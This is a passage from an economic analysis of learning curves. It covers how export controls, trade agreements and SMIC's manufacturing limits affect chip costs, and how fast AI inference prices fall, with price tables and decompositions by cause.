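The bans reduced Huawei's sales in Europe, but it kept a large home market and much of the developing world. Across all telecom equipment, Huawei gained share outside China in the first half of 2026, while Ericsson and Nokia together lost about three percentage points (IEEE ComSoc's *Telecom Equipment Market Extends Recovery as AI Infrastructure Spending Accelerates*). This was partly because demand grew faster for optical and routing equipment than for mobile networks.

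Wright's law suggests that the lost sales raised Huawei's costs only slightly. Suppose a vendor sells half its output at home and loses a third of its foreign sales, roughly the proportional fall in Chinese vendors' share of EU networks. Its output would drop by a sixth. If this lasted until its cumulative production was also a sixth lower than it would have been, its unit cost would be 6% higher at a 20% learning rate, and less than 3% higher at the 9.2% rate that Barwick and colleagues estimated for battery makers.

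Relying on the home market is also risky. ZTE lost world market share in 2025 because of its exposure to China, although it held its share elsewhere. Chinese spending on 5G core networks fell more steeply in early 2026 than in any earlier quarter since 5G arrived, according to Microwave Journal's *Outside China 5G drives core network revenue even higher*.

### Losing inputs

A purchase ban affects only the units a firm would have sold in the countries that impose it, while a restriction on inputs can affect every unit, including those for the home market. Demand in China, however large, can't compensate for chips that Huawei can't buy or make.

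American rules cut Huawei's phones off from both Google's services and 5G chips. *Who Bears the Costs of Technology Sanctions* simulates the loss of both with a model of phone makers and buyers, and finds large falls in sales and profit for Huawei and its sub-brand Honor. Selling Honor made up for only a limited part of the loss. *Threats, Bans, and Competition* (Elsas-Nicolle, 2025) studies European phone sales and finds that Huawei cut its prices by 4.2% on average and held its market share at first. Its position collapsed later, after it had to switch to its own operating system in 2021 and its supply chain was disrupted.

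Huawei's network business faced the same chip rules as its phone business but kept its world lead. One likely reason is that a vendor sells far fewer base stations than phones, so a stockpile of chips lasts longer. Base stations also don't depend on Google's software, and because they plug into a mast's power supply, an older chip that uses more electricity is less of a handicap than in a phone.

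ITIF (2025), an American think tank that wants Washington to rethink its export controls, points out that Huawei raised its share of the world telecom equipment market while the controls were in force, and that American suppliers lost $33 billion in sales to the company between 2021 and 2024. The controls therefore did not drive Huawei out of the network business, but they may have raised its costs. Huawei could have paid more for substitute parts and accepted a lower margin, and outsiders can't see either figure. The controls have constrained Huawei's AI accelerators more, because those need the most advanced chip factories.

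## Did trade agreements and export controls change the cost of chips?

Trade measures have sometimes changed chip prices substantially, but the best historical evidence, on memory chips, shows no lasting change in how fast costs fell. The controls on chip-making tools that began in 2019 are more likely to change how fast costs fall, though only in China, because they push Chinese factories onto a longer manufacturing process that gets harder to improve with each generation.

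### The price floors of 1986

The dispute between the United States and Japan was mainly about DRAMs (dynamic random-access memories), the chips that hold the data a computer is working on. Each generation of DRAM stored four times as much as the last, going from 64K to 256K to 1M. Japanese firms raised their share of the world DRAM market from under 30% in 1978 to about 75% in 1986, while the American share fell from 70% to 20%.

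A slump in computer sales shrank the memory market by 60% in 1985, according to *The U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Trade Conflict* (Irwin 1996). American producers accused their Japanese rivals of dumping, which means selling abroad below fair value, and the US Commerce Department proposed duties averaging about 40% on 256K and larger chips. Japan avoided the duties by agreeing in summer 1986 that its exporters would respect price floors.

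Every quarter the Commerce Department set each company's price floor from that company's own costs, so an efficient firm could still undercut the others. The agreement, which The Wire China published as *Japan US Semiconductor Agreement* (2024), also required exporters to report their costs and export prices to Japan's trade ministry.

The agreement first produced a regional price gap. The Commerce Department set the first price floors using old production data, and by late September the American price of a 256K chip had almost doubled, according to Irwin's *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry* (1996). Chips stayed cheap elsewhere. Traders reportedly bought them in Asia, flew them to Canada or Mexico and smuggled them into the United States. About 25,000 chips fitted in the boot of a car, so a gap of $2 a chip made one trip worth more than $40,000. The department lowered the floors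 the next quarter because the American industry had supplied better data.

The United States also wanted Japan to stop its firms from selling chips cheaply in other countries. The Japanese ministry had no power to set prices, so it pressed firms to make fewer chips and in February 1987 recommended a 10% cut. Many firms ignored the ministry until April, when President Reagan put 100% tariffs on $300 million of Japanese computers, televisions and power tools.

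Once output was restrained, the regional price gap gave way to higher prices worldwide. The price of a 256K memory chip rose from about $2.20 at the end of 1986 to $3.50 at the end of 1988, at a stage when memory chips normally get cheaper every quarter. At a 20% learning rate, that increase cancels the cost reduction from about two doublings of cumulative production.

Irwin attributes the rise mainly to a surge in demand for computers combined with the production cuts, which by then had also held back investment in new factories. Nobody can separate the two causes cleanly, but EPROMs, another type of memory chip, had the same kind of price floors and no price bubble. American firms had never left that market, so Japanese producers had less power over the price. The floors alone were evidently not enough to cause a bubble, which required a concentrated group of suppliers that had restrained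 output just before demand recovered.

Japanese firms made about $1.2 billion in profit on 1-megabit DRAM chips in 1988. Higher memory prices also sped up the entry of Samsung and other South Korean firms, which the agreement did not cover. The American firms that had left the DRAM market did not return. IBM, Hewlett-Packard and other computer makers organised against the price floors, and the two governments dropped them in 1991.

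### How memory chip makers learned

The price bubble could have slowed learning even after it ended. The best data for checking this come from *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994), which covers quarterly shipments by 32 firms over seven DRAM generations from 1974 to 1992.

Chip firms keep their costs secret, so Irwin and Klenow inferred them from prices, market shares and an assumed demand elasticity of −1.8, much as Gerarden and colleagues later did for solar panels. They also allowed for firms that sell below their current cost because each chip they make now lowers the cost of later ones. They then let cost fall with a firm's experience, which they defined as

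experience = own output + α × (output of other firms in the same country) + γ × (output of firms abroad)

If α and γ are both zero, firms learn only from their own production. If both are one, a firm learns as much from a chip made by any other firm, in any country, as from one it makes itself. A high α with a γ of zero would mean that firms learn a lot from other firms in their own country but nothing from firms abroad.

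| Generation | Learning rate | α (other firms at home) | γ (firms abroad) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4K | 21.5% | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 16K | 28.7% | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| 16K, 5-volt version | 14.0% | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| 64K | 22.9% | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| 256K | 19.6% | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| 1M | 18.4% | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| 4M | 18.7% | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| 16M | 16.0% | 0.23 | 0.27 |

The learning rate averaged 20%, and a firm learned about 0.3 times as much from a chip made by a rival as from one of its own, almost regardless of whether the rival was in the same country. Rivals still usually supplied most of a firm's experience, because together they made many more chips. In batteries, by contrast, Barwick and colleagues estimate that a firm learns only 4.4% as much from a rival's output as from its own.

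Irwin and Klenow could not tell how the knowledge spread between firms. Engineers may have carried it when they changed jobs, or firms may have shared it through joint ventures, although Irwin and Klenow found no clear evidence that joint-venture partners learned more from each other than from other firms.

Their weights give a rough estimate of how much costs would rise if firms stopped learning from producers abroad. A firm that made a tenth of the world's chips, in a country where other firms made another fifth, would have experience equivalent to 38% of world output. Without learning from foreign firms, its experience would fall to 16%, and its costs would be about a third higher at a 20% learning rate. The simpler formula for separate blocs gives a 47% increase, because it treats everyone's production as equally useful before the split.

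The price floors seem to have disturbed chip prices but left the cost curve roughly where it was. Irwin and Klenow did not study this question, but they report simple learning rates, estimated from prices and world output, for chips sold during and after the floors. The rate was 16.5% for the 1M chip, which came to market shortly before the floors and sold under them for years. It was 20.2% for the 4M chip, which sold both during and after them, and 16.0% for the 16M chip, whose data start at about the time they ended. All three rates are close to the 18–24% of earlier generations, and the floors can't explain why the 16M chip had the lowest. However, there are only six quarters of data on the 16M chip, and a small effect could easily go undetected in these estimates.

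Experience making one generation of chips did little to lower costs in the next. Irwin and Klenow found a marginally significant link in only two of the seven generations. If this also holds for today's processors, leading in older chips would give a country little cost advantage in newer ones, and falling behind in one generation would not necessarily leave it as far behind in the next.

### A simulated trade war

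In *Market Access and International Competition*, Baldwin and Krugman (1986) modeled the 16K chip to ask whether a closed home market had let Japan become a chip exporter. In their model, each firm chooses its factory capacity at the start of the chip's generation. As the firm gains experience, a larger share of its chips work, so output grows and prices fall. They took a 28% learning rate from an earlier government study and assumed that firms learn nothing from rivals within a generation.

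Baldwin and Krugman adjusted their model until it reproduced the market of 1978–1983, with six large American firms and three Japanese ones. American firms sold much less in Japan than the model predicted, and a hidden trade barrier equivalent to a 26% tariff accounted for the shortfall. When they removed that barrier from the model, no Japanese firm found it worthwhile to enter, a seventh American firm did, and the Japanese price fell from $1.47 to $1.37. In the model, protection had created a Japanese export industry, but it cost Japanese buyers more than the country gained.

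In a second simulation, each country shut out the other's chips. The price rose by 1% in the United States and by 49% in Japan, to $2.19. The smaller market bears nearly all the cost of a split, as in the formula for separate blocs.

The 49% is probably too high for the period, since Irwin and Klenow later found slower learning and strong spillovers between countries. Baldwin and Krugman were uneasy about their model because, to explain how so many firms survived, they had to assume much weaker competition than seemed plausible. They also suspected they had overstated the advantage of size.

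### Making advanced chips without the newest machines

ASML is the only company that makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, and the Netherlands has kept it from selling them to China since 2019. In 2020 Huawei lost access to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. The United States restricted a much wider range of chip-making tools in October 2022, and Japan and the Netherlands added their own limits in 2023.

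Lithography prints a circuit by shining light through a patterned mask onto a silicon wafer, and shorter wavelengths can print finer lines. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, while the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines that Chinese factories use work at 193 nanometres. One DUV exposure can print lines about 80 nanometres apart, but the finest wires on an advanced chip are less than 40 nanometres apart.

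A factory without EUV can still make closely spaced lines in several steps. Engineers print a set of widely spaced lines, coat the sides of each line with a thin film and remove the original line. The two films remain, leaving twice as many lines at half the spacing. Repeating the procedure halves the spacing again. Further masks then cut the lines into useful shapes. Each round adds deposition, etching and cleaning, and every new layer has to line up with those below it to within a few nanometres.

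SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, has pushed this method far. STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner (*Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, 2026) took apart Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone chip, which SMIC makes on its newest process, N+3, and found wires only 32.5 nanometres apart, consistent with two rounds of doubling. N+3 fits 113 million transistors per square millimetre, slightly more than TSMC's N6, an older process that uses some EUV. The comparable wires on N6 are about 40 nanometres apart and need only one round. SMIC therefore gets about the same density with more steps, higher costs and a less mature process.

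They estimate that SMIC could reach 138 million transistors per square millimetre in its next generation and 164 million in the one after. Each generation would increase density by about 20%, but would need more masks or new manufacturing steps, such as moving the power wiring to the back of the chip. If a finished wafer also became 20% more expensive each time, the cost per transistor would stop falling. SMIC does not publish costs by process, so outsiders cannot check how close it is to that point.

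This is one of the few cases where trade policy could plausibly change the slope of a cost curve. In the model by McNerney and colleagues, a technology improves more slowly when each change disturbs more of its other parts. Multiple patterning has that effect because a small shift in one layer can ruin the layers that depend on it. A tariff on finished chips would not have changed how SMIC makes chips.

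### How many chips work

The extra steps also reduce the yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. In the simplest model, defects fall at random, so

yield = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the area of the die, the piece of silicon that holds one chip. AI accelerators have very large dies, so they suffer most.

The public yield figures for SMIC are low and second-hand. Tom's Hardware cites a Bloomberg report of about 20% for the largest dies of Cambricon, a Chinese AI chip designer. Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC's Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%* gives an estimate of 30% for Huawei's Ascend chips at the end of 2025, taken from a fragment of a bank report posted on social media. For N+3, Tom's Hardware quotes an analyst at TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart, who expects significant yield problems but gives no number.

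A factory pays for the whole wafer whether or not the chips work, so each good chip costs three times as much at a 20% yield as at a 60% yield, before counting the more expensive wafer. Some faulty chips can still be used in weaker products, which reduces the loss.

Huawei seems to have designed its latest chip, the Ascend 950, around this problem. Epoch AI, a research group, reports that the 950 has two logic dies of about 400 square millimetres, while the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best AI chip of 2025, has two of about 665, and it thinks yield is the likely reason. If 30% of the larger dies work, the formula implies about 0.18 defects per square centimetre, and 48% of the smaller dies should work. Each wafer would then give 1.6 times as much usable silicon, though each chip would be smaller.

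Low yields are also normal for any immature process. Irwin and Klenow note that a new memory chip could start with 90% of output unusable and end with under 10%, and most of the learning in their data came from that improvement. SMIC's 2025 yields may be at an early point on a normal learning curve, in which case they will rise with practice. If they stall at 30–50% because the process has too many steps, the curve itself is worse. Telling these cases apart would require yield figures over several years, which SMIC does not publish.

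### Huawei's chips against Nvidia's

*China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, compares Nvidia's and Huawei's published plans. Nvidia's best chip was then about five times as powerful as Huawei's on total processing performance, a measure of raw arithmetic that American regulators use. The plans implied that the gap would grow to seventeen times by the second half of 2027. This measure overstates the performance users get, especially from Huawei's chips. Researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek found that Huawei's 910C delivers about 60% of the performance of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022.

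McGuire also notes that the Ascend 950 chips planned for 2026 have less processing power than the 910C. TSMC made nearly three million Ascend dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, in breach of the controls, so the 910C may be weak evidence of what SMIC can do. The 950 is better evidence because it depends much more on SMIC.

The gap in 2027 may turn out smaller than McGuire projected. Huawei has since brought its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, forward by three quarters to the first quarter of 2027, according to *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-owned *Global Times*. The new date is a company target, and Huawei had not yet shipped the chip.

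Energy use is the other handicap. In April 2025 SemiAnalysis, the research firm that runs the STEEL laboratory, estimated that Huawei's system of 384 Ascend 910C chips needs about 2.3 times as much electricity per calculation as Nvidia's 72-chip system of the time. Huawei's phone chip is also less efficient than its competition. STEEL Team and colleagues report that Apple's low-power core does 20% more work on 1 watt than Huawei's fastest core does on 4.5 watts, or more than five times as much per watt. SMIC's process explains only part of that gap, because Apple's designs are also better.

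### A worse curve or a protected one?

People who study these facts draw two different conclusions. McGuire thinks the controls work, arguing that SMIC is stuck at 7-nanometre technology, that Huawei can't make up for weaker chips by producing more of them, and that the gap will keep growing.

On the other view, the controls have given Chinese chipmakers a large captive home market that they could not have won in open competition. SMIC's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was 36% higher than a year before, and its profit nearly tripled to $479 million (James, 2026, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*). Chinese customers supplied 90.8% of its sales in the third quarter (Ma, 2026, *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*). Much of that revenue comes from ordinary chips, so it is a better measure of how much SMIC can spend than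 of its progress on advanced chips.

Both can be true, because they concern different parts of Wright's law. Protection increases a firm's production, so its costs fall faster. Missing tools raise costs at any given level of cumulative production and may also reduce how much costs fall as production grows. Chinese batteries support the first effect, since CATL and BYD gained quickly behind a list of approved suppliers. But both companies could buy any machine they wanted, so their gains don't show how missing tools affect costs.

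SemiAnalysis gives what it calls a conservative estimate of SMIC's capacity for chips of 7 nanometres and below: 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, which is growth of a third a year. If cumulative output grew at the same rate, it would double every 2.4 years, and a 20% learning rate would cut costs by about 9% a year. McGuire assumes that Nvidia's chip production grows by 50% a year, which would cut costs by about 12% a year on the same assumptions. So even if SMIC learned just as much from each doubling, its costs would rise by a few per cent a year relative to its rivals' for as long as they grew faster. SMIC's costs may fall faster than this for a while, since its experience with these processes started from a small base.

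China is short of chipmaking capacity, which Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, consider a more immediate obstacle than chip design. The government has responded by spreading the technology. STEEL Team and colleagues say that SMIC is licensing its two newest processes to the Hua Hong group at the government's direction, and that sanctions aimed at SMIC alone will become less effective as other factories learn those processes.

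Hua Hong should reach only several thousand 7-nanometre wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* found that chipmakers improve through deliberate work on yields rather than through volume alone, and that they lose some knowledge when a process moves to a new production environment. Spreading production to a second company makes China harder to sanction, but some know-how may be lost in the move, which may slow learning at first.

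The controls have probably raised the cost of Chinese chips by much more than protection has lowered it so far. It is unclear whether the controls have also lowered the learning rate. The most useful evidence would be the yield of the Ascend 950 over its first two years and whether SMIC's next process is cheaper per transistor than N+3.

### What national supply chains and tariffs would cost

China is trying to build nearly the whole chip supply chain at home, and other governments are paying for parts of their own. In 2021 the Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' lobby, estimated that making every region fully self-sufficient would take at least $1 trillion in upfront investment and make chips 35–65% more expensive overall.

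At a 20% learning rate, that increase cancels 1.3 to 2.2 doublings of cumulative production. It is a level shift because it comes mainly from duplicating expensive factories that then run at a smaller scale. The estimate describes an extreme case that no government outside China has attempted, and it comes from an industry that sells worldwide and wanted subsidies without a breakup of the market. It is still in the same range as this section's other figures, 33% from Irwin and Klenow's weights and 49% for Japan from Baldwin and Krugman's model.

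Tariffs have affected chip costs far less. The United States has taxed Chinese-made semiconductors at 50% since January 2025, but the tariff does not cover chips inside finished products, which is how many Chinese chips arrive. In January 2026 it added a 25% tariff on a narrow group of advanced AI chips. Chips for American data centres are exempt, so this tariff falls mainly on accelerators that pass through the United States on their way to China. The price is unchanged for nearly all other buyers.

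### Why chips became dearer in 2026

Memory chips and AI accelerators both became more expensive in 2026, after decades in which computing got cheaper almost every year. Epoch AI estimates that, over the long run, the computing power a dollar buys in AI chips grows by about 30% a year, so the cost of a given amount of computing falls by about 23%. A year with no improvement would leave the cost 26 log points above that path. If the price of computing is about as noisy as the price of solar panels, chance alone would produce a deviation that large in roughly one year out of twelve. So even if computing power per dollar didn't improve at all in 2026, that one year wouldn't show that the trend has changed.

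Trade measures also look like a poor explanation for higher prices outside China. An export control removes buyers from the world market, which should make chips cheaper for those who remain. Nvidia earned 20–25% of its revenue in China before the controls, and it has since sold those chips to other customers. Losing the Chinese sales could have raised its costs by reducing its production experience, but not by much. If its cumulative output were a fifth lower as a result, its costs would be 7% higher under Wright's law with a 20% learning rate. Nvidia's chief executive said that production doubled in 2025, and at that pace the company would make up the difference in about four months.

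Demand for AI better explains the price rise. Accelerators need high-bandwidth memory, a special kind of DRAM, and memory makers moved factory space to it from ordinary DRAM. That left less ordinary DRAM for phones and computers while data centres were buying more memory of all kinds. Prices rose in countries with and without trade barriers, as they would after a worldwide surge in demand.

Controls on equipment may have made the memory shortage worse. CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, already supplies some of the memory in Huawei's phones. STEEL Team and colleagues judge those chips to be roughly one generation behind Samsung's. CXMT announced mass production of its fifth-generation DRAM in September 2026, and without the controls it might have expanded sooner. If that had added 5% to world supply, memory would have been about 3% cheaper at the demand elasticity that Irwin and Klenow used.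 Buyers can't cut back quickly in a shortage, so the effect could be several times larger, but it would still be small compared with the surge in demand.

The export controls affect chip prices much more inside China. SMIC's factories were 93.7% full in the second quarter of 2026, and the company told customers to expect higher prices. Strong demand would have filled the factories even without the controls. But if Chinese chip designers could order from TSMC, its wafer prices would limit what SMIC could charge. Without that limit, the same surge in demand raises prices more in China than elsewhere.

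Today's limits on Chinese capacity could affect world prices the way held-back investment did before the 1988 bubble, raising them little in an ordinary year and more in a shortage.

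## How fast does AI inference get cheaper, and why?

Inference means running a trained AI model to get answers. At a fixed level of ability, it has become roughly 5 to 10 times cheaper every year, a much faster decline than for solar panels, batteries or chips. Most of the decline comes from better algorithms and model designs, and a small part comes from cheaper hardware.

AI companies charge by the token, a unit of text that averages about three quarters of a word. They quote separate prices per million tokens for input, the text sent to a model, and output, the text it generates, so "$2/$10" means $2 for input and $10 for output.

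People use "the price of AI" to mean three things. The price per token of a class of model is what a company charges for its cheap, middle or flagship model, however good that model is. The price at fixed capability is the lowest price of any available model that reaches a given score on a given test. The cost of finishing a task with a frontier model is the number of tokens the best model at the time uses, multiplied by its price per token.

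These quantities can move in opposite directions within weeks. In June 2026 OpenAI charged $5/$30 for GPT-5.6 Sol, the most powerful model in that family. It released a new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, at $10/$50 on 3 September, and GPT-6.1 Sol at $2/$10 on 29 September. Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, found GPT-6.1 Sol about as good as Astra in personal use. So the input price of OpenAI's flagship doubled between June and early September, and then the price of Astra's level of ability fell by 80% in less than four weeks. Neither figure gives the cost of a particular job, because the models may need different numbers of tokens to do it.

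### Price per token by class of model

Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, collected 62 list prices from 2020 to early 2026 and sorted the models into cheap, middle and flagship tiers by price and market position. The price of cheap models halved every 1.10 years, which means it fell by a factor of about 1.9 a year. The price of middle models halved every 1.55 years, or by a factor of about 1.6 a year.

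Flagship prices had no clear trend. Du had only 12 of them, and a steady yearly decline explains 3% of their variation. The other two fits are also loose, explaining 19% and 31%. Du attributes the lack of a clear flagship trend to the high prices companies charged for new reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer.

Prices fell unusually fast in the second half of 2026. The table compares older and newer models in the same class. The data come from OpenAI's price lists, including its rates for ChatGPT Work and Codex, and from Anthropic's *Pricing* and *Claude Fable 5.2*.

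| Company and class | Earlier model | Later model | Change in input price |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, cheap | GPT-5.6 Luna, $1/$6 | GPT-6 Luna, $0.10/$0.50 | −90% |
| OpenAI, middle | GPT-5.6 Terra, $2.50/$15 | GPT-6.1 Terra, $1/$5 | −60% |
| OpenAI, upper | GPT-5.6 Sol, $5/$30 | GPT-6.1 Sol, $2/$10 | −60% |
| OpenAI, flagship | none | GPT-6 Astra, $10/$50 | new class |
| Anthropic, cheap | Claude Haiku 3.5, $0.80/$4 | Claude Haiku 4.5, $1/$5 | +25% |
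| Anthropic, middle | Claude Sonnet 4, $3/$15 | Claude Sonnet 5.5, $2/$10 | −33% |
| Anthropic, upper | Claude Opus 4.1, $15/$75 | Claude Opus 5.5, $4/$20 | −73% |
| Anthropic, flagship | Claude Fable 5.1, $10/$50 | Claude Fable 5.2, $8/$40 | −20% |

The OpenAI rows cover only about three months, but the cheap model's price fell more in that time than Du's rate implies for three years. Both companies also added a new class above their previous best, so the price of "the flagship" depends on the date, which fits with Du finding no trend.

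Headline prices also leave out the discount for cached input. An AI agent on a long task rereads the whole conversation at every step, and the provider can store the processed text and charge much less for rereading it. Anthropic cut this charge from $1 per million tokens on Claude Fable 5 to $0.25 on Fable 5.1, while keeping the headline prices at $10 for input and $50 for output.

A coding job that rereads 10 million cached tokens, takes in 200,000 new ones and writes 50,000 would cost $14.50 on Fable 5, $7.00 on Fable 5.1 and $5.60 on Fable 5.2, ignoring the fee for storing text. Woolf gives a higher estimate of the saving from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, at 70–75%. That would be right if cached tokens made up nearly all of the bill, but in this example they make up 98% of the tokens and only about 70% of the bill on Fable 5.

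*The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026) describes two indexes of what customers actually pay. One, a volume-weighted index from the data firm Silicon Data, fell 54% between late May and late October 2026, to just under $1 per million tokens. The other, from the spending-management company Ramp, fell 48% from its peak in late February. Part of each fall comes from customers switching to cheaper models or reusing more cached text, so neither index tracks the price of a fixed class of model or level of ability. Ramp's index covers only OpenAI and Anthropic, though, so customers leaving for other suppliers can't explain its fall.

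### Price at fixed capability

In 2025 Epoch AI made the best-known estimate of how fast a given AI ability gets cheaper. It used six tests, including GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions. Epoch treated each new record score on a test as a threshold, listed the later models that reached it at a new lowest price, and fitted a line to the logarithm of price over time. Prices fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year depending on the test and threshold, with a median of 50-fold. The price of matching GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond fell 40-fold a year.

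The fastest estimated price declines come from very short series. Four models in turn set the lowest price for matching GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond: GPT-4o at $7.50 per million tokens in May 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at $6.00, Gemini 1.5 Pro at $2.19, and Microsoft's Phi 4 at $0.12 in December. A line fitted to those four prices falls about 900-fold a year, but the price fell about 60-fold over the seven months of data. Epoch left out reasoning models because they use so many more tokens that their price per token is misleading.

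Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, measured the price of running a whole test instead of the price of a token. They multiplied the tokens each model used by the lowest price any provider charged for that model, with prices from April 2024 to November 2025. Then they fitted

log(price of running the test) = β₀ + β₁ × (score) + β₂ × (time)

where the score enters as log(score / (1 − score)), because each further point gets harder to gain near the top of the scale. The coefficient β₂ gives the yearly change in price for a fixed score. Their main estimates use only models that no earlier model beat on both score and price. They also ran the calculation on open-weight models alone, which anyone may download and run.

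| Test | Yearly fall in price, all models | 90% interval | Yearly fall, open-weight models | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3-fold | 2.4–11.5 | 4.6-fold | 2.2–9.6 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3–25.9 | 4.7-fold | 1.9–11.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 4.7-fold | 0.7–32.2 | too few models | – |

The software estimate rests on 13 data points, and its interval includes a rise in price. The science estimate is better, but its interval still includes a slowdown in the price decline from 5-fold to 3-fold a year. Prices also fell much faster for high-scoring models. On GPQA Diamond, they fell 31-fold a year for the best-scoring group of models and 1.7-fold for the worst-scoring group.

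Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons why their figures are so far below Epoch's. They count the extra tokens that reasoning models use, their data begin after the early years when prices may have fallen unusually fast, and they have nearly ten times as many models per test. Epoch's newer estimate is closer to theirs. *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (Epoch AI, 2026) describes the earlier estimate as poor evidence for this question, partly because developers may have trained models on test material, and puts the decline "very roughly" at 5- to 10-fold a year.

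That article gives an example from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve 27% of them. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million and cost about a third as much in total. That is a 5-fold fall in cost per year, even though the price per token nearly tripled.

More recently, OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) reported that the company's own GPT-5.6 Luna matched the best models of a year earlier at about 6% of their cost per task, a 17-fold fall. OpenAI published this on the day it cut Luna's price by 80%. If the 6% reflects the new price, the same comparison a day earlier would have given about 30%, or a 3-fold fall. One price cut can therefore change an estimate based on a single model by a factor of five.

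Du's factors of 1.9 and 1.6 are compatible with factors of 5 to 10, because a cheap model from 2026 is far better than one from 2023. If the price of a fixed ability falls 5.3-fold a year and the price of the cheap class falls 1.9-fold, buyers of cheap models get the remaining factor of 2.8 as better models. Sorting models partly by price widens the gap, because a mid-tier model that becomes very cheap may then count as a cheap one.

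### The cost of a frontier task

Gundlach and colleagues find that running the best available model on their tests became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, because the best models got bigger and wrote far more text per question. In an extreme case from late 2024, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

Some of the progress at the frontier therefore came from using more computing. On GPQA Diamond, scores at a fixed cost improved about half as fast as scores overall. On the mathematics and software tests, most of the improvement remained after controlling for cost.

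These trends widen the price gap between new and old abilities. If the cost of a frontier task triples in a year while the price of last year's level falls 5-fold, someone who accepts last year's level pays a fifteenth of what a frontier user pays. Epoch gives a hypothetical example in which an AI first completes a complex piece of software work at a cost of $50,000. If the price fell 10-fold per year, the same work would cost $500 two years later.

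Forecasters have to specify which of these prices they are predicting. A government can use the price at fixed capability to estimate how soon many people will be able to afford an ability that exists today. The cost of a frontier task matters more for the race to build the best models, and it has been rising.

### What makes inference cheaper

The price of a token depends on what a chip costs to run for an hour, how many tokens it produces in that hour, and how much the seller adds on top:

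price per token = (cost of a chip-hour ÷ tokens produced in that hour) × markup

Better hardware lowers the cost of a given amount of computing. Better algorithms and smaller models reduce the computing needed per token or the number of tokens per answer. Running chips closer to full capacity spreads their cost over more tokens, and competition lowers providers' markups.

Gundlach and colleagues use open-weight models to separate some of these causes. Several companies can host the same open-weight model and compete on price, so its lowest price should stay close to the cost of running it. The decline in open-weight prices therefore measures technical progress. If prices across all models fall faster, the difference probably reflects shrinking margins on closed models.

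They next remove the effect of hardware, which leaves a factor of about 3 a year for algorithms. This slightly understates algorithmic progress because they assume that the cost of computing falls by 30% a year, a factor of 1.43. The Epoch AI estimate they cite is that performance per dollar rises by 30% a year, a factor of 1.3. The table uses 1.3.

| Cause | Yearly factor, GPQA Diamond | Yearly factor, AIME |
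|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Algorithms, model design and use of capacity | 3.5 | 3.6 |
| Lower margins on closed models | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| All causes multiplied | 5.3 | 11.7 |

On a logarithmic scale, hardware accounts for 16% of the decline on the science test and 11% on the mathematics test. Algorithms, model design and use of capacity account for 76% and 52%, respectively. The margin row is the least certain because it comes from the ratio of two estimates whose intervals overlap widely. It also depends on hosts of open-weight models charging close to cost, which may not hold if some charge more for faster answers or sell at a loss to gain customers.

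Du attributes 104% of the fall in cost to software and model design, and −1% to hardware, but doesn't explain how these shares were calculated. They point in the same direction as the table but add little evidence.

**Algorithms and model design.** A model's running cost depends mostly on its active parameters, the numbers it multiplies to produce each token. Developers can reach the same quality with fewer active parameters through distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one, or through a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only a fraction of the model. DeepSeek's V3 model uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters per token.

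The cost per active parameter also falls. In speculative decoding, for example, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all at once. Other methods store intermediate results so the chip does not recompute them. In that earlier analysis, the price of input tokens fell almost twice as fast as the price of output tokens, which matters because reasoning models and agents generate many output tokens.

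Models can also learn to solve a problem in fewer steps, as in the FrontierMath example. This saving doesn't appear in any price per token.

**Use of capacity.** No public figure separates the savings from busier chips from the savings from better algorithms, because companies don't publish how busy their chips are. The nearest numbers come from OpenAI, which used GPT-5.6 Sol to rewrite some of the software that runs its models. The new code cut the cost of serving the model by 20%, and a series of experiments raised the efficiency of token generation by more than 15%. Together they would lower cost by about 30%. Gains from busier chips are limited because a company that halves its cost by raising utilisation from 40% to 80% can't double utilisation again.

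**Margins.** OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80% five weeks after announcing the model. If the whole 30% saving applied to Luna and the new price still covers its running costs, the original price was at least 3.5 times the original running costs. If the original price was lower than that, either Luna's costs fell by more than OpenAI disclosed or OpenAI now sells it at a loss. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) mentions pressure from cheaper Chinese open-weight models, which would also explain a smaller margin.

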